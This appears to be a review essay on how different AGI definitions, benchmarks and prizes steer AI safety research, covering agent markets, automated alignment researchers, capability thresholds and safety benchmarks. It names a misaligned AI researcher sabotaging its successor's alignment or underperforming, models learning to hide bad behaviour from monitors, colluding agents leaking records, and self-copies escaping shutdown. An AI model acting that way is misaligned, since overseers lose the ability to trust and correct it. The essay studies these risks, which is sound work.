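The decision to postpone work on goal drift rests partly on a benchmark, ARC-AGI, whose designers meant it to be easy for people and hard for AI. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that models learned too little while running for the danger to be close. They cited ARC-AGI and a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who expected AI to lag behind people at this kind of learning for a long time. They also argued that the architecture of current models limits how much step-by-step reasoning they can do. They wanted researchers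 to keep measuring how much models learn while running, to notice when goal drift became more plausible.

Leading systems have since passed 90% on all three ARC-AGI tests, though on the third only when they could keep their earlier reasoning, so one reason for waiting has largely gone. The scores are the kind of warning that Shah and colleagues asked for, and a good reason to test whether a model's goals change during very long sessions. They don't show that goals drift, because a model can learn the rules of a game without pursuing different goals afterwards, and they don't resolve the argument about architecture.

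Shah and colleagues also describe what would prove them wrong about current methods. If progress stalled before AI became dangerous, much of their research would be less relevant, but there would also be much less danger. If developers switched to a different kind of AI, many of the plans would no longer fit and the company would have to plan again. Dangerous abilities might also come from several easily copied components working together. Safeguards on one component wouldn't help much then, because an attacker could rebuild it without them.

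### Many limited agents

Eight months later, another group at Google DeepMind built a plan around that third possibility. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general by itself. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". To write a financial report, for example, one agent could ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then combine the results.

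Patchwork AGI requires agents with different strengths and a common way to find and instruct each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to create specialist agents because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. They also expect the network to remain sparse and patchwork AGI to come later if connecting agents stays expensive.

The research they favour resembles financial regulation more than model training. Agents would trade in a controlled market where each has a verified owner and leaves a record that nobody can alter. An agent that takes on risky work would put down a deposit and lose it if it acted maliciously or negligently. A sudden rise in activity would trigger an automatic slowdown. Overseers would keep some trigger levels secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.

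Such a market is worth running only if it affects the outside world, and every connection to that world is also a route for harm. Requiring human approval for important actions would help, but a fast network could produce far more requests than people can read. Tomašev and colleagues present this as an unsolved problem and want to start with small, controllable markets.

They still include work on individual models, since each agent would have to be aligned and hard to manipulate before it could enter the market. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe pair. Suppose one agent can read a hospital's records but can't contact anyone outside, while another can email anyone but can't see the records. Neither can leak a patient's file alone, but together they can if the first passes the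 file to the second. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the larger worry that simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has separately.

Eric Drexler proposed a similar picture before large language models became widely useful. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become general as a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. A translation service might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but only translate text. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" fills the role that "general" has in "artificial general intelligence".

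Drexler therefore favoured research on dividing large jobs into bounded tasks, predicting what people would approve of, and automating AI development. He gave less weight to the older fear of a single agent that rewrites itself, because he thought services could deliver the same benefits and would probably come first. He still expected many risks, including services that help people do harm or build dangerous agents.

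Large language models have weakened part of his case. One model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, so generality doesn't have to come from assembling thousands of services. As single models become more capable, a patchwork also becomes less necessary. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage software tasks of less than three hours, and two months later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours. But a more capable model can also coordinate other agents better.

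A demanding definition of AGI can make multiple agents seem more necessary than they are. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coordinated agents are a foreseeable path to AGI, which they take to require optimal performance across an almost infinite range of tasks. No single model or person meets that standard. The case for needing many agents is weaker if AGI only has to match a well-educated adult.

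Some evidence suggests that capable agents don't become more capable just by interacting. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined whether MoltBook, a large online society of AI agents, could answer questions better than its best member. Agents commenting alone were right 0.19% of the time and the group 0.14%, roughly a hundredth of what one leading model achieved. Most of that gap arose because 98.4% of posts received no comments, but even where agents did reply, the group did no better than separate commenters.

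This is evidence against the idea that general intelligence will emerge wherever enough agents can talk. It is much weaker evidence about agents that someone pays and coordinates, which are the more likely kind of patchwork. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) attributes some group failures to the way agents share what they know, a problem that better agents won't necessarily fix. It also notes that experiments often change the agents' roles, memory and voting rules together, so nobody can tell which change helped.

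A fairer test would compare the best single model with a coordinated group on a wide range of tasks, giving both the same budget. If the single model always did as well as the group, there would be little reason to expect AGI to arrive first as a patchwork. Rules for interacting agents would still matter, because the leak in the hospital example doesn't require general intelligence.

### Superintelligence beyond human checking

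At Level 4, about one skilled adult in a hundred is still better than the AI at a given task, so a developer could in principle hire such people to check its work. A developer could not do this with superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, so even a large team of experts might not be able to check its work.

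The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked for years on the assumption that such a system could arrive before people had learned to supervise it. Its researchers doubted that methods tested on weaker AI would keep working on an AI able to understand and defeat the tests. They therefore favoured theoretical questions, such as how an agent could justify trusting a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to design an agent that wouldn't resist correction. They paid much less attention to how the models of the time behaved.

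*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes one problem that this kind of theory uncovers. An idealised reasoner considers many possible explanations of what it observes, and some include simulations of other agents. Those agents might have an incentive to influence whoever makes decisions based on the explanation. It's hard to say whether anything like this could happen in a language model, and researchers who expect AGI from current methods have had little reason to prioritise it.

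In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it didn't expect alignment research to succeed in time. So people with the same expectation about superintelligence may do theoretical research or campaign to stop development, depending on how much time they think is left.

Other researchers expect to extend human supervision gradually. Shah and colleagues think amplified oversight could work for AI that is moderately better than its overseers, though perhaps not for superintelligence. For more capable systems, they rely on "bootstrapping", in which each aligned system helps to align the next. Bootstrapping can fail even if every step is quite reliable. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving alignment and failures are independent, alignment has a 77% chance of surviving five steps and a 60% chance of surviving ten. Better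 oversight at each step might improve those odds, but a subtle fault in one system could make the next step less reliable.

Superintelligence might arrive soon after AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying the yearly growth from hardware (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times). If that continued and all the growth went into running copies of one model, a developer with 1,000 copies of an AGI could run a million three years later. Whether a million copies would be a superintelligence depends on how well they work together. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of AI and AI that improves AI.

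Researchers can test part of this now by asking non-experts to judge answers that experts can check. If criticism from AI kept the non-experts accurate as the questions got harder, gradual supervision would look more promising. If their accuracy fell once the gap in knowledge became large, MIRI's doubts would look stronger. A long halt in AI progress near the human level would make both lines of research less urgent.

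### An automated alignment researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to have AI do most of the work of figuring out how to align superintelligence. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave the team four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

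A human-level automated researcher was a much easier target than superintelligence because people could still hope to check its work. The team planned to develop a training method that didn't depend on people judging everything, search the resulting model for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them. It left aligning superintelligence to the automated researcher.

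In one early experiment, the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. GPT-4 did clearly better than the weaker model, but worse than when it was trained on correct answers. The result was mildly encouraging, though the weaker model's mistakes may not resemble those of human supervisors.

The plan depended on alignment research being easier to check than to do. That is true of a proof in Lean, but less clearly so of an argument that a model has no hidden goals. In METR's November 2026 evaluation, the models did poorly on tasks that needed judgement, which suggests that AI can take over the programming in alignment research well before it can choose the questions or judge the answers.

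Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, rather than making an automated researcher their main goal. They expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates at first, because both involve running experiments and preparing data. If safety research speeds up much less than capability research, solutions may come too late. Suppose that without AI, people would need two years to solve a safety problem that would become dangerous in three. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, the solution takes eight months and the problem becomes dangerous after 12. If AI makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only 1.2 times as fast, the solution takes 20 months and comes eight months too late.

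A misaligned automated researcher could also sabotage its work, for example by building a subtle flaw into the method for aligning its successor. Shah and colleagues point out that preventing obvious damage isn't enough, because a model that does no harm may still not try its best. To benefit from its research, people need the model to be aligned already.

Developers would therefore need a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe. An automated researcher works inside the company, so the argument has to cover its training and internal use as well as any public release. Shah and colleagues describe several forms such an argument could take:

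- The model isn't capable of causing severe harm.
- People would notice harmful behaviour in time to prevent the damage.
- Training rewarded the intended goals, so the model should have learned them.
- Researchers understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out harmful behaviour.

The argument from inability works only for fairly weak models, and anyone who sets out to build an excellent researcher is deliberately building a model that will be too capable for that argument to apply. Monitoring helps, but if developers also train the model to satisfy the monitor, it may learn to hide bad behaviour. The argument from training has to cover situations that didn't come up in training, and interpretability research is far from good enough to support the argument from understanding. A run of successful research projects isn't enough to show that the model is safe, because a sabotaged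 result might look the same as a good one.

### Particular dangers, without AGI

Developers can avoid the word "AGI" by naming the abilities they fear. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, researchers work out how someone could use AI to cause severe harm. They then set a capability threshold, link it to test scores, and prepare safeguards before models reach it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also link safeguards to particular abilities.

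Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI:

- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
- **Self-sustaining AI** can run indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence.
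- **Recursive AI** can do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI.
- **Replacement AI** does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

A system could fit one of these descriptions and still get a low AGI score. Planning for particular dangers therefore favours computer security, restrictions on access and tests of single abilities, and sets aside the question of whether a system is generally intelligent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe systems in more detail, rating their autonomy, power to affect the world, complexity of goals and generality. They warn that rules which ignore such differences could burden harmless systems and leave dangerous ones insufficiently regulated. For example, a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps might need little oversight, while one that acts independently might need close monitoring.

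The timing of a threshold depends on how long the safeguards take to build. If an ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months, developers have to start building them when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. That makes forecasts of a single ability more useful here than a date for AGI.

A threshold protects only against dangers that someone has foreseen, and most of these tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. If a system below every threshold caused severe harm, that would be strong evidence against relying on thresholds. So would harm caused by two systems that each passed the tests alone but crossed a threshold together.

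### The effect on society

A charitable funder, unlike an AI developer, has to decide how much to spend on AI and how much on other causes, such as global health, so it needs to know how large the effects of AI will be and when they will come. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) explained the foundation's interest in AI in terms of transformative AI, which he defined by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

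Cotra, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, made the idea more exact in the report that Shah and colleagues cite. She considered software that would raise the world economy's growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At 3% the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. Since nobody can observe that growth in advance, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train such software and when a developer could afford it.

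Defining AI by its effects favours research on timelines, economics and government policy as well as technical alignment. Funders can set aside the dispute about whether a machine is really intelligent. However, technical researchers learn very little from the definition about the system they have to align. Transformative AI could be one agent, a network of services or a program that designs better drugs, and each would need different safeguards.

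AI could also transform society without becoming much more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If they are right, methods that only the richest companies can now afford would become available to almost anyone, even if the best models stopped improving. Other obstacles would remain, though, since companies also have to reorganise their work and some tasks will still need people.

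A funder would have reason to change its priorities if very capable AI became cheap and widely available but the economy still grew at its usual rate. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the view that AGI could be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone. But ordinary growth would be weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a system can help someone start a pandemic without first speeding up economic growth.

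### One jagged system under all six targets

Suppose a company builds a model that outperforms nearly every AI researcher on projects of up to a week. It remembers nothing between projects unless someone gives it notes, and even then it often misses what matters. The model isn't AGI under a definition that requires human-level ability in every faculty.

| Target | Does the model meet it? | Is it urgent? |
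|---|---|---|
| Exceptional AGI | Unclear, because "a wide range of tasks" has no figure attached | Yes, since the plan covers both misuse and sabotage of research |
| Patchwork AGI | Not by itself | Yes, once other agents can make up for its poor memory |
| Superintelligence | No | Partly, because few people can check its research |
| Automated alignment researcher | Nearly, for short projects | Yes, both as a tool and as a risk |
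| Capability thresholds | Yes, if its skill extends to a listed danger | Yes, if it crosses a threshold |
| Transformative AI | Depends on what its research leads to | Yes, if it speeds up science or AI development enough |

Researchers in the six programmes would not dismiss the model because of its memory, but they would look for different dangers. People working on thresholds would test whether it can design a pathogen or automate AI development. Tomašev and colleagues would want to know which other agents it can reach. The researchers in these programmes would disagree most about whether to use the model for alignment research, because it could be very helpful if it is aligned but do lasting damage if it isn't.

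The model's poor memory gives some protection, because it can't easily pursue a secret plan for months if it depends on notes that its supervisors can read. But a small improvement could remove this protection quickly. Suppose a long project takes ten sessions and fails if the model loses something essential at any of the nine hand-overs. If the model has a 50% chance of keeping what it needs at each hand-over, it completes about 0.2% of such projects. If an upgrade raises that chance to 95%, it completes about 63%.

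Someone who measured only finished projects would see an almost useless system become a very useful one, although only one ability had improved. Shah and colleagues rely on the assumption that general ability will not make large, sudden jumps. For a jagged system, that assumption is much safer if developers measure the weakest abilities separately and repeat their safety tests whenever they improve one.

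### Work that helps under every definition

Some problems arise whatever kind of system researchers expect. *AGI Safety Literature Review* compared the research agendas of several institutes in 2018 and found overlaps. Berkeley and DeepMind both wanted agents that could resist deliberately misleading inputs, and DeepMind and OpenAI were both working on the problem of systems that behave badly when conditions change. A single powerful model, a market of agents and an automated researcher would all need protection against both problems.

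Shutdown is another example. The review warned that an agent might start copies of itself on other machines, and that those copies might not receive the shutdown command sent to the original. Tomašev and colleagues have the same concern about tasks that one agent delegates to others, so they want overseers to track everything an agent has started. An automated researcher that launches hundreds of experiments would need the same tracking.

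Better ways to judge difficult work would help people supervise superintelligence, check automated research and settle disputes in a market where AI judges decide who gets paid. Tests of particular abilities would help anyone setting a threshold and could show which agents might become dangerous together. Keeping a model's parameters secure makes sense even for a system far from AGI, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards.

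Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful to someone who intends serious harm. They think AI can in principle be aligned without increasing misuse, and they consider robustness and good governance essential in any case. A developer who makes a model more obedient therefore also has to decide whose instructions it should follow, and which of those it should refuse.

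## Whether benchmarks and the AGI goal redirect research

A research plan describes what people intend to do. To show that a definition of AGI or a benchmark changes what they do, we need evidence that they moved time, money or computing power because of it.

The effect of company targets on research is hard to assess. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power that would have been a large shift in resources, but the team lasted less than a year. Only OpenAI could show whether it has moved staff from other work to its current target, an automated AI researcher. Prizes leave a better public record because they have a start date, rules and published results.

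### Methods that spread through ARC Prize

The ARC Prize competition opened in June 2024, offering $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize (2024) reported that by the end of the year at least seven well-funded startups had "shifted priorities" to work on ARC-AGI, and that it had heard from several large corporate laboratories with new internal projects. This is unusually direct evidence that an AGI benchmark redirected research, but it comes from the organisers, who don't say how many researchers switched to ARC-AGI or what they had been working on.

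The competition also spread test-time training, which lets a model adapt to each puzzle's rule. The team MindsAI introduced the approach to the contest, many rivals adopted it, and the winners used it to reach 53.5%, according to The Decoder. The best teams combined test-time training with program synthesis, which searches for a short program that turns each example's input into its output. Either method alone reached only about 40%.

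The contest very probably caused this change among the entrants, since they were competing for a prize and could see which approach scored well. Its effect on the rest of the field is much less certain. Reasoning models also do extra computation when they answer a question, but OpenAI must have started work on o1 before the contest opened, because it released the first version only three months afterward.

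The prize's requirement that winners publish their methods did not persuade every team to do so. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code private and so gave up its claim to the prize money.

*ARC Prize 2025* reports that teams submitted 90 papers in 2025, up from 47, although the number of teams hardly changed (1,455, up from 1,430) and the number of entries fell by 15%. The best paper earned $50,000, while the highest score earned $25,000. That is a strong incentive to explain an idea, though some teams would surely have written their papers anyway. For 2026 the foundation added prizes for the best open-source entries midway through the contest, so that other teams could build on those entries. Tufa Labs won the first of these prizes with a small language model that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing and running programs.

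### DeepMind's contest for missing tests

In March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities in DeepMind's 2026 framework that existing benchmarks cover worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues set aside two $10,000 awards for each ability and four $25,000 grand prizes for the best entries overall. Because the awards were the same for each ability, entrants had better odds in tracks with fewer rivals, which may have drawn some of them to the least popular abilities.

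GAUGE, a benchmark built by researchers at Eros Innovation, won one of the grand prizes, according to the company's press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026). It tests whether a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. This fills part of the gap in metacognition, since a model may report low confidence and still answer as if it were certain. The researchers ran GAUGE on eight models, with questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

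*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports complaints that another grand-prize winner was largely the work of an AI. It relies on an online discussion and offers no proof. But the risk is real, because a prize for benchmarks also rewards entries that only look good, and judges have to tell the difference within weeks.

The contest shows that a company can buy new tests quickly. It is less clear whether the contest redirected research, because the winners might have studied these abilities anyway. Better evidence of redirection would be if papers on the five abilities increased faster than papers on the other five faculties, or if developers reported GAUGE scores when they released a model.

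In November 2026 Google DeepMind offered another $50,000, this time for simple tasks that leading models still get wrong. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the contest accompanies Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time. Most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do, so developers have had less reason to compete on reliability.

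### Publication and shared datasets

A researcher who wants to publish a new method usually has to compare it with older ones, which is easiest on a dataset where others have already reported scores. Each new paper that uses the dataset gives the next researcher another reason to use it.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster examined records of which machine-learning papers used which datasets. They found that most research communities were concentrating on fewer datasets over time, although natural language processing was a partial exception. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

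These figures are better evidence than a survey of opinions because they describe what researchers did, but they don't show that the datasets drew people away from better questions. Concentration also makes methods easier to compare, because researchers test them on the same data. The study predates the current generation of language models, which developers test on dozens of benchmarks at once.

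### How Safetywashing separates safety from capability

A benchmark may also misdirect researchers who stay on the same subject. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, people who try to raise its score may make models more capable without otherwise making them safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common such benchmarks are. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

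They began with 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores on each to have the same mean and spread. A model's capability score is its position on the first principal component of these scores:

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is the weight that the principal component gives it. For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the scores. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model of the time, had a capability score of 4.85, and a very small Qwen model had −7.56.

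Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings. They used Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks (this form assumes no ties). Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and opposite ones −100%.

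For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
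| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

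The first four benchmarks rank models much as a capability test would. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model and present that as a gain in safety. This wouldn't work for sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

Two measures of calibration can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, the squared error that forecasting tournaments use, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only 20.1%. To see why, suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly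 calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better), entirely because the first is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, and leave those that larger models will probably solve anyway. They want researchers to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. They also consider alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, because people can argue plausibly either way about whether a problem is separate from capability, and only measurement can settle the question.

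### Objections to the correlations

A high correlation doesn't mean larger models will solve the problem. Spearman's method uses only the models' rank order, so if the weakest model scored 3% on a safety test and the strongest scored 5%, the correlation could be 100% even though every model failed. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking at how steeply scores rise with capability. But a researcher choosing a problem also needs to know whether scores will be high enough before systems become dangerous.

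The correlation also doesn't show what caused the scores. Developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, which would make safety and capability rise together even if neither caused the other. A method that improved TruthfulQA scores without changing the model's size could still be a real advance. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could hold the model constant, but they expect developers to ignore that constraint once a benchmark is popular.

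Ren and colleagues have a weaker case against benchmarks used for research on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI that they can't easily check. Models' scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, have a 77.7% correlation with capability. But an oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure how much AI help improves a person's judgement. Ren and colleagues didn't measure that improvement, which is different from the model's own score.

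A strong negative correlation with capability also makes a benchmark predictable. The biology benchmark's correlation is −87.5%, so its results are even easier to infer from a model's capability than those of ETHICS, whose correlation is 82.2%. Developers can't use the biology benchmark to make a larger model look safer, so Ren and colleagues reasonably consider it resistant to safetywashing. But for ordinary models, it adds little information to a capability score. It is useful for checking whether an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model worked.

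*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) objects more broadly that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the model. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. On this view, separating a safety score from capability leaves out part of the danger. A developer would still want to know which part of a score its safety work had changed.

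### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test therefore depends on which number a developer reports.

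The main score, F1, also has a worse fault. A program that labels every record "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading anything. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Another benchmark in the study, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that declines. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models that took all three main tests, but that score may partly reflect incompetence. The model correctly recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records.

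Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. The correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is better but still few. It measured a correlation of 28.5% between capability and CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes. If the models were independent, that result would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 60%. The classification of some benchmarks as unrelated to capability is therefore uncertain, while the very high correlations are much more reliable.

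*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models in similar ways. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The study doesn't treat this disagreement as proof of bad design, since "bias", for example, may cover several separate problems. But the disagreement lets developers choose a benchmark that suits their model, and a researcher who improves one bias score may leave the others unchanged.

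All these studies measured models, not what researchers did. They show that someone working to raise a safety score could be improving capability instead. To show that this has diverted safety research, someone would have to track what safety teams worked on and whether their methods improved anything besides capability.

### The case against AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to the goal itself. They describe six "traps" that already affect AI research and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

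| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and believe that they agree |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals make it unclear which result would refute a claim |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat choices about which abilities matter as purely technical |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt |
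| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have little say |

Generality debt can delay testing. Engineers test a product under its normal operating conditions, but a system advertised for every purpose has no normal conditions. Its developers can then put off checking whether it is fit for, say, a hospital until a hospital is already using it.

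The same vagueness can lead to bad science. If a team sets out to make a model "more general" without specifying how, it can find a sense in which it succeeded after seeing the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that researchers often present this kind of exploration as a test of a hypothesis they had from the start.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite as a goal lottery the long neglect of deep learning while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from rules that human specialists supply. They doubt that ARC-AGI prevents similar mistakes. Although its founders wanted to encourage new ideas, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see it as another leaderboard that brings extra press attention to whoever is on top. The spread of test-time training among entrants fits both views, because it was a new approach in the contest and soon became the standard one.

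They recommend setting many different, specific goals and giving users and experts from other fields a larger role in choosing them. The argument that vague goals produce worse research is convincing. Their claim that AGI in particular aggravates the traps is plausible, but they support it with examples and don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. The neglect of deep learning also shows that a field can misdirect its research for other reasons.

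In their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effects, because those effects depend on how quickly people adopt and adapt the technology. A nuclear test is obvious to everyone at once, but a company could announce AGI without giving governments or businesses a clear reason to act differently the next day. This is a good argument about the wider economy, but it applies less well to AI that does AI research, because a developer can use such a system itself long before most businesses have adopted it.

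In 2026 Yann LeCun and three co-authors proposed aiming for adaptable specialisation instead of AGI. They doubt that humans are truly general, and they prefer systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at particular important tasks. Their proposal would replace the list of human abilities with a measure of learning. But ARC Prize already defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, so the proposal departs further from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition than from Chollet's.

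### The case for a shared yardstick

People who want to keep AGI as a goal agree that the term is vague, and they want to make it more precise. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a shared framework, people make subjective claims about AGI, nobody can track progress and policymakers can't prepare well. Companies will probably keep announcing AGI whatever academics prefer, and an agreed test would at least let outsiders check the announcements.

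Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a version of this view. They acknowledge that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps they describe by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks, and they don't rule out a definition that avoids the rest. But they give three reasons for dropping AGI as a goal. First, people usually want it as a single unifying aim, which conflicts with having many aims. Second, the word has become so closely associated with hype that careful definitions won't fix the problem. Third, if the field does need one overall goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

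The first reason is a weaker objection to using AGI as a measure than to using it as a goal. A profile of ten faculties doesn't require anyone to improve all ten, and a hospital could use it to reject a system with a poor memory. But a measure with prize money attached easily becomes a goal, as ARC Prize intended. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' replacement goal, benefiting people, is at least as vague as AGI, and researchers would have to turn it into specific aims before they could test anything. Their demand for specificity is therefore more useful than the goal they propose.

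Many researchers already seem to give AGI a low priority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. In the same survey, 76% said that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

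The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show what the respondents worked on, and its question about scaling came before the advances of 2026. Opinion among academics also has limited influence on where the largest resources go. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power that big companies use for AI research. Several of those companies have made AGI their stated aim.
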